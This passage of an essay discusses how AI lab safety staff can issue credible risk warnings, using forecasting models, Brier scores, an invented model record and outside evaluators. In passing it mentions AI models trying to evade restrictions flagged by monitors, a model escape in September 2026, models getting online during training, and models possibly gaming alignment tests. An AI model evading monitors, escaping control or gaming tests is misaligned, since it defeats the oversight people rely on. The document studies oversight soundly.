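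Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

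OpenAI says the researchers lost their jobs over confidential information, while the researchers say they lost them for pursuing safety in ways the company found inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without the findings of OpenAI's investigation, but neither involves a false alarm, because the attack METR was investigating had really happened. If the researchers are right, the same could happen to people whose predictions had all been correct.

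The firings could still affect the next warning. In their letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about them to staff and the public had made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. Nobody has published evidence on whether this happened. Six weeks later, employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were still voicing strong concerns, but anonymously and to a reporter. They may have given up on telling their managers, told them without result, or spoken only because the reporter asked.

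## Should safety staff warn less often in order to be believed?

Safety staff who expect executives to ignore them might keep quiet about smaller risks so that people will listen when they warn of a large one. Roulston and Smith built a model in which this works because listeners lose patience with false alarms. In conditions like those at an AI lab, though, holding back would probably achieve little, and getting executives to act on sound warnings would achieve far more.

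### When fewer warnings do more good

The basic cost–loss rule, which tells a forecaster to warn whenever the chance of harm exceeds the cost–loss ratio, assumes that everyone responds. Roulston and Smith drop that assumption. Their model uses five quantities:

- p is the forecaster's probability that the event will happen on a given day.
- w is the warning threshold, the value of p above which the forecaster warns.
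- q is the compliance rate, the share of warnings that listeners act on.
- c is the cost–loss ratio.
- J is the average daily cost of precautions and losses together, as a fraction of the loss from one event.

In the simplest version, the forecasts are reliable and every value of p is equally common, so the event happens on half of all days. If nobody ever takes precautions, J is ½. The forecaster warns on a fraction 1 − w of days, and listeners pay for a precaution after a fraction q of those warnings, which adds qc(1 − w). The event follows a warning on (1 − w²)/2 of all days, and precautions prevent a fraction q of those losses. So

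J = ½ + qc(1 − w) − q(1 − w²)/2.

If compliance is the same at every threshold, J is lowest when w = c, which is the ordinary rule. But a lower threshold produces more false alarms, so compliance should fall with it. Roulston and Smith start with the simplest assumption, q = w. Listeners then heed a tenth of warnings when the threshold is 10%, and all of them when the forecaster warns only if certain. Replacing q with w gives

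J = ½ + cw(1 − w) − w(1 − w²)/2.

At the lowest point of this curve its slope is zero, so c − 2cw − ½ + 3w²/2 = 0. The best threshold is therefore

w = (2c + √(4c² − 6c + 3))/3.

In the fable, where a wolf costs the villagers $600 and c is 0.1, the best threshold is about 59%.

| Warning threshold | Compliance rate | Cost per unit of loss (J) | Villagers' average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0.10 | $57 |
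| 10% | 10% | 0.46 | $276 |
| 59% | 59% | 0.33 | $199 |
| No warnings | – | 0.50 | $300 |

The boy cuts the villagers' costs by 28% by warning less often. Their costs would fall by 79% if he kept the original threshold and they heeded every warning. At the higher threshold, about a third of the wolves arrive without warning, and the villagers still ignore 41% of the warnings they get. Explaining false alarms may improve their response. Mackie (2023), in a briefing note for University College London's Warning Research Centre, writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as readily to the next warning.

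The assumption that q = w is harsh. At a threshold of 10%, 55% of the boy's alarms are true, yet the villagers heed only 10% of them. James Bliss and colleagues found that people respond roughly as often as alarms are right. If the villagers did that, the best threshold would be 37% and holding back would save only 11%. The villagers in the model are also unwise to wait for the boy at all. Wolves come on half of all days, so they could turn out every day and pay only $60.

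### Which case does a lab resemble?

Roulston and Smith also tried a more realistic version, in which high probabilities are rarer than low ones and listeners' tolerance for false alarms can vary. Compliance is w raised to the power λ. Listeners heed every warning when λ is zero, and they tolerate false alarms less as λ rises.

Raising the threshold for warning helps most when confident forecasts are common and listeners are only moderately intolerant of false alarms. It can cut costs by more than half at a cost–loss ratio of 0.01, and by about 30% at a ratio of 0.1. The saving is below 5% when confident forecasts are rare and listeners are very intolerant, because such listeners respond only when the forecaster is nearly certain, which is rare.

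Confident forecasts of AI misuse are probably rare. In the hypothetical release described earlier, a $20 million delay would prevent a $1 billion attack, so c is 0.02. Suppose the safety team's risk estimates average 5%, with higher ones increasingly rare, and the chance that executives heed a warning again equals the team's threshold for giving one. If the team warns at 2%, the average cost of a release is $49.3 million, barely below the $50 million it would be if the lab ignored the team. The best threshold is 8.7%, which lowers the cost to $48.2 million. If the team warned at 2% and executives heeded every warning, the cost would be $16.5 million.

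The conclusion doesn't change much if executives are more patient. With λ at 0.2, they would heed 46% of warnings at the 2% threshold, and raising the threshold to the best level, 3.8%, would save about 3.5%.

Holding back warnings could become more useful if models grow so dangerous that staff often see a high chance of harm. Staff also often make confident forecasts about what a model can do, such as whether it will break into a test network. But colleagues can check those forecasts themselves, so staff have less need to hold them back to protect their credibility.

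Better tests can make warnings more persuasive without anyone withholding warnings. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, used game theory to study an authority that orders evacuations and a person who decides whether to obey. They concluded that more accurate detection of threats could prevent much of the waste caused by the cry wolf effect. Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, and a test classifies 80% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones correctly. A model flagged by this test has a 17% chance of being dangerous. If the test classifies 95% of each group correctly, the chance is 50%. An executive who considers only the lab's own losses, and therefore requires at least a 20% chance of danger before agreeing to a delay, would reject a warning from the first test and accept one from the second.

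### The case for saving credibility

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for restraint, saying in a 2024 interview that "it's actually dangerous to cry wolf" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He thinks a company that calls a model risky when people can see that it isn't, or loads it with burdensome precautions, will antagonise people and lose its say in the debate. He said laws could backfire in the same way, because engineers who had to test something clearly harmless would decide that the risks were nonsense, which could lead to a lasting consensus against regulation.

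Amodei's answer was the "if-then" commitment, under which a company imposes strict precautions once tests show that a model is dangerous. He said the trigger needs a buffer so that the company is unlikely to miss the danger. This limits how often a lab takes expensive precautions without requiring anyone to stay silent. A researcher can still report a 1% chance of an attack without asking for a delay. Amodei has since defended openness about risks, though he was talking about public trust in AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported him as saying that honesty was no worse for credibility than the alternative and might be better.

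Staff shouldn't warn about everything. In Rigos and colleagues' model, an authority that orders an evacuation whatever its detectors show gives people no information, so their beliefs don't change. A safety team that objected to every release would have the same problem.

It is harder to say whether a researcher should keep quiet about a real but modest risk. Suppose she sees a 5% chance of an attack from the current model and expects a later one to carry a 30% chance. Delaying the current model would save $30 million on average, and executives heed 80% of her warnings, so warning about it is worth $24 million. A heeded warning about the later model would be worth $280 million. Even if people will probably treat the first warning as a false alarm, she should still give it unless doing so would make them about nine percentage points less likely to heed the second.

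In Bolton and Katok's experiments, one error lowered the odds that people would follow flat advice by about 9%. That would reduce her 80% to a little over 78%, at a cost of about $4 million, so she should speak up. But the case for silence is stronger if more is at stake later. With six later warnings as serious as the second, the losses would slightly exceed the $24 million. The case for silence is also stronger if her colleagues lose faith faster than those students did, which nobody has measured inside an AI lab.

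### What silence costs

In Roulston and Smith's model, listeners lose trust only after false alarms. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated a thousand years of floods in a society that also loses trust when forecasters miss a flood. In one run, a series of false alarms over about ten years made a later flood more damaging, even though forecasters correctly warned of it. When a false alarm destroyed much more trust than a miss did, a relatively high threshold for warning was best. Trust mattered most where floods were rare, because forecasters had few chances to earn it and people forgot the last disaster. Sawada and colleagues admit that data don't fully support their assumptions about how trust changes.

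In that model, forecasters gain trust only by giving a warning that comes true, so staying silent on a day when nothing happens earns them none. A safety team that says little for years may therefore avoid false alarms without building any credibility, and then lose what it has when it fails to warn of the first serious attack.

Withholding warnings also makes a researcher's lack of objection less informative. Suppose 20% of models are dangerous and she can always tell which ones. If she reports them all, executives can safely release any model she doesn't object to. If she keeps quiet about half of the dangerous ones to save her credibility, a model she doesn't object to has an 11% chance of being dangerous. Executives who know she does this would have to worry about every model they release, and those who don't know would release dangerous models thinking they were safe.

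Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that an adviser may withhold a true warning to protect her reputation, even when she and the decision-maker want the same thing. The decision-maker suspects that she may be biased, as executives might suspect a safety researcher of wanting to delay every release. A biased researcher would always call for delay, so each warning makes an honest researcher look more biased, even if it turns out to be right. If the honest researcher cares enough about being heard in future, she will say that a dangerous model is safe. Executives who understand her motive will then stop believing her reassurances too, and her advice becomes worthless.

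In Morris's model, even a correct warning damages the adviser's reputation, which complicates any plan to save credibility for one unmistakable danger. Morris acknowledges that concern for reputation also discourages biased advisers from exaggerating and lets decision-makers learn whom to trust. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost information depends on how likely the adviser is to be biased and how much the later decisions matter.

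Waiting for a grave danger to warn about can also mean losing early evidence. In December 1990 the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell told NASA that the heat-shield tiles on the space shuttle had about a one in 1,000 chance per flight of causing a fatal accident. She would have said nothing if she warned only of likely disasters. She recounts that NASA raised the pay of tile technicians, whose turnover had worried her, and used her map of the riskiest tiles to decide which to inspect first.

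NASA accepted only part of the warning. In *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, Paté-Cornell writes that the agency apparently thought her figure was too high because several flights had passed without the loss of a tile. A contractor reduced it to one in 3,000 by counting tiles that had fallen off in flight instead of those technicians had found badly glued. After two more tiles came off, the figure returned to about one in 1,000. In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia was lost after debris struck its left wing. The next day, NASA asked Paté-Cornell for a copy of her report because it had lost its own. She hadn't predicted the accident exactly, because she hadn't studied the panels on the edge of the wing, where the debris seems to have hit first. But her early warning led to some useful repairs and gave NASA twelve years to make others.

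A researcher who warns less often in order to be believed also has to guess how her colleagues will react to false alarms. In Roulston and Smith's model, with a cost–loss ratio of 0.01 and all probabilities equally common, the best threshold for warning is about 30% for fairly patient listeners (λ = 0.2) and 58% for impatient ones (λ = 1). A forecaster who sees a 40% chance of disaster should therefore warn the first group but not the second. Roulston and Smith say that the real relationship between thresholds and compliance is poorly understood and may shift with recent false alarms. At a lab, it might also shift with a new chief executive or a rival's launch, and safety staff have no special skill at predicting how colleagues will respond to such events.

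Some people think that holding back makes warnings less persuasive. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advises people who work on AI policy to say what they believe "loudly and often". It argues that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a concern and take it less seriously. This claim rests on the writer's experience of conversations, and a confident manner can't make up for a bad forecast. But it is a reason to doubt that people who rarely mention a danger will easily sound convincing when they do.

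### Letting the listener choose the threshold

Roulston and Smith advise forecasters to give probabilities, so that they don't have to guess how patient their listeners are or what their cost–loss ratio is. Experiments suggest that probabilities also weaken the cry wolf effect, though they don't remove it.

A warning can reach people without the probability behind it. When Roulston and Smith wrote, Britain's national weather service, the Met Office, issued early warnings of severe weather when it was at least 60% confident. They suggested that people's imperfect compliance might justify such a high threshold. In 2011 the service began to combine the likelihood of harm with its severity, and it now grades warnings yellow, amber or red. A yellow warning can mean likely but minor disruption, or severe harm that forecasters think less likely, according to the Met Office's *How are weather warnings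 categorised?* The change lets forecasters warn about unlikely disasters. But *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (2023) points out that the public usually gets the warning without an explicit statement of likelihood. An executive who sees only a yellow box on a summary of a new model's risks would also not know how likely the harm is.

Some decisions also need a yes or no from the forecasters themselves. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group has to say whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, not just report a 30% chance that it has, because the company has to know which safeguards to apply. Staff must also decide which risks are worth an executive's time. Paté-Cornell argues that nobody can filter out weak signals without a value judgment about how bad false alarms and misses are. Reading a paragraph is a much smaller burden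 than delaying a release, so staff can reasonably report a risk at a far lower probability than they would need to ask for a delay.

Finally, a researcher who worries about her reputation can understate a risk as easily as she can withhold a warning. In the hypothetical release, reporting a 5% chance of an attack as 1% would be enough to persuade an executive who trusts her that the delay isn't worthwhile.

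## How can a lab keep false alarms from costing it the true ones?

A lab can limit the damage from false alarms by having staff write warnings that colleagues can check later, by trying less burdensome precautions first, and by deciding before a test which results will delay a release. Experiments and experience in other fields support some of these measures. But nobody has published a trial of any of them inside an AI lab, so the rules labs published in 2026 mostly show what the companies intend to do.

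### A warning that colleagues can check

Many people remember OpenAI's worry about GPT-2 as a flat claim that the model was too dangerous to release. A written warning is harder to misremember if it includes a probability, a time limit and a definition of harm, because colleagues can check it before they decide that the researcher was wrong. The record below is for an invented model, Heron, which a lab plans to release on 1 April.

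| Entry | What the researcher wrote on 3 March |
|---|---|
| Warning | Criminals will use Heron to attack hospitals. |
| What counts as harm | An attack puts computers at ten or more hospitals out of action for at least a day, and logs or an outside investigation show that Heron did most of the hacking. |
| Time limit | One year after release |
| Probability | 5% without further protection |
| Likely loss | $1 billion |
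| Evidence | Heron broke into three of ten test networks, and two criminal groups have the means to use it. |
| What would change the estimate | A test on ten harder networks: 21% if Heron breaks into two or more, 1% if it doesn't |
| Precaution | Run the harder test, which takes a week and costs $1 million. If Heron breaks into two or more networks, delay the release by a month, at a cost of $20 million, to build a filter that should stop four attacks in five. |
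| Dissent | An engineer puts the chance of an attack at 0.1%. |

If no attack follows, the researcher can point to her written forecast to show that she never called one likely. But if she had written that there was a 60% chance of an attack, a year without one would count against her judgement.

Mackie's briefing note on public warnings compares a properly constructed warning to fire insurance, which nobody calls a mistake when the house doesn't burn down. She recommends stating the uncertainty in every warning and telling people what forecasters don't know. Bolton and Katok's experiments support giving probabilities, since students who saw probabilities were less put off by past errors. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding a time limit and a definition of harm to the warning helps further.

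The definition is the hardest part to write. Criminals might use Heron to write the emails that trick hospital staff and then do the hacking themselves. The researcher's definition excludes that attack, but a colleague could reasonably say that her warning had come true. It helps to name someone in advance who has no stake in the argument and will settle doubtful cases. A company may prefer not to keep such records, because the hospitals' lawyers could use a written 5% warning against it after an attack.

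### Scoring the forecasts

Mackie also recommends that agencies track the false alarm ratio to measure how well a warning system performs. That is a poor measure for rare dangers, because even when warnings correctly give a 5% chance of danger, 95% of them will be false alarms. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is fairer. To calculate it, you square the difference between each probability a person gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), then average the results over all their forecasts. A perfect score is zero, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

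Suppose the researcher and the engineer who disagreed about Heron also made forecasts about three events that would show sooner who was right.

| Event | Researcher | Engineer | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers get past the new filter within a week | 70% | 20% | Yes |
| Someone tries to use Heron against a hospital within three months of release | 60% | 10% | Yes |
| A working way around the filter circulates online within three months of release | 40% | 10% | No |

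The researcher's score is (0.09 + 0.16 + 0.16)/3, or about 0.14. The engineer's is (0.64 + 0.81 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.49, which is worse than if he had said 50% every time.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If the researcher believes the chance of an event is p but reports r, she should expect a score of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The last term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when she reports what she believes. If she reported a 5% chance as 30% to get the executives' attention, she would add about 0.06 to her expected score.

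Scoring works worst for small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a serious attack is 5% for each release. A forecaster who says 5% will beat one who says 1% by an average of only 0.0016 per release. That lead would take about 475 releases to reach twice its standard error, a common rough test of whether a difference is more than luck. Until an attack happens, the forecaster who says 1% will have the better score, and one who says zero will have a perfect score. Meteorologists can score thousands of forecasts a year, but a lab has only a few major releases, so it has to rely mainly on quicker questions like the three about Heron.

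Scoring can also make people vaguer. Someone who writes that Heron "could cause serious harm", rather than giving a probability such as 5%, can't be scored and can claim to have been right whatever happens. A lab can discourage this by requiring a probability from anyone who requests or opposes an expensive precaution. If the rule covered only the people who warn, the engineer could say that Heron seemed fine without risking a bad score. People can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions, such as whether the company's website will be working tomorrow, so a fair comparison between two people uses only questions that both answered.

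Labs are far from keeping such scores publicly. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report how their models do on alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as people intend, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

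### Cheap precautions first

The harder test in the Heron record costs $1 million, and a delay costs $20 million. The researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that Heron will break into two or more of the harder networks. If the lab releases Heron at once, the expected cost is $50 million. If it delays at once, the expected cost is $30 million, because it pays for the delay and still has a 1% chance of an attack. If it runs the test first and delays only if Heron breaks in, the expected cost is about $21 million.

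Testing first also leads to far fewer unnecessary delays. If the lab delayed 100 models like Heron, about 95 of the delays would be unnecessary because no attack would have happened. If it ran the harder test first, it would delay about 20 models, about 16 of them unnecessarily. But the 80 models it released without the filter would lead to slightly less than one attack in total, on average.

With a graded response like this, each mistaken warning wastes less time and money, so people have less reason to resent whoever gave it. The support for this approach is mostly the arithmetic. Bolton and Katok's results weakly suggest that past errors matter more when protection is expensive, but nobody has measured whether less expensive precautions help safety staff keep their standing.

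O'Brien and colleagues designed their range of restrictions partly to make companies more willing to act as a precaution. In their hypothetical example, a political group misuses a model, and the company limits most customers but exempts emergency services and other users whose work is critical to safety. It lifts the limit after several months, once it has identified the culprits and put other protections in place.

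OpenAI has described a monitor it uses for long-running models. If the monitor flags a possible attempt to get around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often without weakening the protection. When staff replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions, and staff judged the missed actions to be of low severity. This is some evidence that the monitor catches bad behaviour, although OpenAI was testing its own system. The test didn't measure how staff respond to a colleague's warning.

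Cheap precautions can be too weak, or take too long when a danger is developing quickly. Managers may also take the cheap step and consider the matter closed. In the Heron example, an executive could pay $1 million for the test, hear that the model broke into four networks, and still release it on schedule. Some precautions also become impossible after release. The restrictions O'Brien and colleagues propose don't work for a model people have already downloaded.

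### Conditions agreed before the results

To prevent that, the executives can agree on 3 March to delay the release if Heron breaks into two or more of the harder networks. When it breaks into four, nobody has to decide how far to trust the researcher. An agreed condition keeps the damage to her reputation from affecting the decision, though it doesn't prevent the damage itself.

When a detector stops work automatically, engineers can blame the detector for a false alarm, and no analyst has to defend her judgement. In November 2026 OpenAI said that it trains its frontier models without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a halt, after which research models stop producing output within 35 seconds.

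OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. For training runs, it wants a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, so someone with a doubt doesn't have to prove that disaster is coming. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as in aviation or nuclear power. One safety case has already failed, in the escape of September 2026.

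There is some evidence that OpenAI has a standard for releasing models and will hold back one that falls short. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported in September 2026 that the company had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". The report doesn't show that OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results, which would make the decision independent of anyone's credibility.

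Companies can also rewrite their conditions. OpenAI once promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, according to Fortune (2025), it replaced that promise and said it would consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. It also stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and relied on its terms of use and monitoring for violations to deal with political propaganda. Its staff had feared similar misuse of GPT-2. There is no public evidence that the quiet outcome in 2019 influenced the change, but the change shows that a company can drop a whole category of warning without rejecting any particular one.

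A lab should improve its rules as it learns more about its models, but a change is suspicious when it lets through a model that was about to fail. The lab could reduce that suspicion by applying changes only to later models, publishing its reasons, and giving an outside body a dated copy of the old rules.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a stricter system, in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file "if-then" plans with a public authority. Each plan would state what would make the filer act, what it would do and what resources it would commit. The authority would date and compare the plans, and a company could forfeit a bond if its own trigger was met and it did nothing. No such registry exists. Mengesha expects companies to resist precise triggers because they reduce managers' freedom, which is useful when competitors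 are close behind.

He also warns that false positives erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, so the cry wolf effect can weaken a rule too. If Heron's successors kept breaking into test networks and no hospital ever came to harm, executives might lose patience with the test even if they had no grievance against the person who wrote it. People can also classify a danger with the consequences of the classification in mind, as WHO officials did when they graded Ebola in 2014.

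### A delay that nobody has to ask for

Anthropic is trying a precaution that doesn't depend on a warning. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Because the wait applies to every such model, no employee has to argue for it, and nobody can call it a false alarm if the two weeks pass without incident.

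A two-week wait is very short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that the company is six model generations away from losing control, and calculates that the waits would add up to 84 days. Lifland is less dismissive. His group's modelling suggests that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. He also sees value in practising the technique, an argument some people also made for delaying GPT-2.

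Amodei has proposed a longer wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, which Lifland's group estimates would delay the automation of office work by three and a half to five months. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless his competitors do. Anthropic describes its 14-day wait as an experiment, so it can end the practice. The wait also only provides time, so a researcher who finds something alarming on the tenth day still has to persuade someone to extend it.

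### Reviewing a warning after a quiet year

After Heron broke into four of the harder networks, the lab delayed it by a month and released it with the filter on 1 May. A year later, no attack had met the researcher's definition of harm. A salesperson who remembers only that the safety team cost the company $20 million would probably call this a false alarm.

The time limit in the record sets the date for a review. The lab gives the original record to two people from another team without telling them how things turned out. They decide that 5% was a fair estimate after the first test, but that the estimate after the second should have been 10% rather than 21%, because staff had given Heron a hint on one of the networks. The filter was expected to prevent four attacks in five, so the delay made sense at any estimate above 2.5%, and the reviewers conclude that it was the right decision.

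The reviewers look at the outcome only after that. Logs show that someone tried twice to use Heron against a hospital and that the filter blocked both attempts. The reviewers can't tell whether either attempt would have grown into an attack on ten hospitals, so they record the result as "unresolved, possibly averted".

They then consider how much to trust the researcher in future. With the filter in place, her 21% implied about a 4% chance of a serious attack, and the engineer's estimate implied almost none. The year without a serious attack should therefore lower the odds in her favour by about 4%. If her three quicker forecasts were independent of one another, they should multiply those odds by 14. After the review, she has more credibility than she had in March, although the attack never happened.

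Research on outcome bias is a good reason to hide the outcome from reviewers, but it doesn't prove that this works in a company, where most people will already know it. The lab could remove the names from the record and mix it with older records that had different outcomes. It could also ask the reviewers to judge the decision in the week the executives make it, and keep their judgement sealed until the time limit expires.

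Published procedures cover accidents more fully than warnings that no accident follows. O'Brien and colleagues include an "after-action review" in their plan, but as part of the response to an incident. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases have a section on investigating incidents in which a model misbehaved. A warning followed by a year without incident wouldn't trigger either process, so the people who bore the burden of the precaution would be left to draw their own conclusions.

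Those people need an explanation. Mackie recommends explaining false alarms to the public, though she cautions that people respond differently to one false alarm than to a series of them. Her advice should apply at least as well to a sales team, whose members can ask questions. In Heron's case, the reviewers could tell the sales team about the two blocked attempts and admit that the 21% figure was too high. The explanation will sound less like an excuse coming from the reviewers than from the safety team.

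Some of the evidence may be too sensitive to share, and an explanation doesn't compensate people for what they lost. If salespeople lost bonuses because of the delay, the lab could lower their targets for that month. Otherwise they will have a personal reason to oppose the next warning, however well they understood the last one.

### Protecting people who are honestly wrong

A researcher who expects a false alarm to hurt her career may never record her warning. A lab can promise not to punish anyone for a warning given in good faith. It can still give her next forecast less weight if her track record is poor, because that is a judgement about evidence, not a penalty.

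The written record also helps establish good faith, because it shows what a researcher knew when she gave the warning. Good faith means she reported what she believed and didn't hide evidence against it. A researcher who told executives the risk was 30% would keep the protection even if she turned out to be wrong, but not if she was telling a friend it was 5%.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against safety staff who report, with reasonable cause, a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports, though anonymous reports can't add to anyone's forecasting record. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't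 cover many of the warnings safety staff give.

American aviation has a similar arrangement, in which pilots can report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA and the regulator will usually waive the penalty. But that system protects people who report past events, and it is easier to show good faith about those than about predictions.

No promise can prevent less visible penalties, such as passing a researcher over for promotion or leaving them out of meetings. A company can also give another reason for dismissing someone. The dispute over OpenAI's three dismissals shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether the stated reason is the real one.

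### Evaluators from outside

When executives no longer trust the safety team, they may still believe someone else who has looked at the same evidence. An outside evaluator can confirm an unpopular warning or tell the safety team that it has exaggerated. Either finding should carry more weight than the lab's own, as long as the evaluator sees enough evidence to judge and has no reason to please the company.

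Anthropic began giving the research institute METR "employee-like access" in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

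In its first large assessment, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

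The result bore on a claim in Anthropic's public risk report from August, which had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

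METR's evaluators saw a document the public couldn't see, noticed that the published version sounded more certain, and said so. This is the best evidence so far that outside access can help. An employee who made the same complaint would have had to persuade the managers who approved the report. It is harder to establish whether METR's finding changed any decision.

The arrangement also has limits, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check how it reached those conclusions. They have to rely on METR's reputation, which a few false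 alarms could damage, as they could an employee's.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

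METR's reports two months later partly address this, because people afraid of offending Anthropic would have been unlikely to dispute its account of its own threshold. The reports don't address the point about authority. METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. An evaluator that needs the company's permission to see anything has trouble meeting the operational requirement, and may soften a finding to keep its access.

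Amodei has proposed a law that would require every frontier AI company to admit embedded evaluators, and Lifland's group supports the idea. Such a law would make it harder for a company to remove evaluators who gave an unwelcome warning. It would also need to specify who chooses the evaluators, since a company could otherwise look for those least likely to cause trouble.
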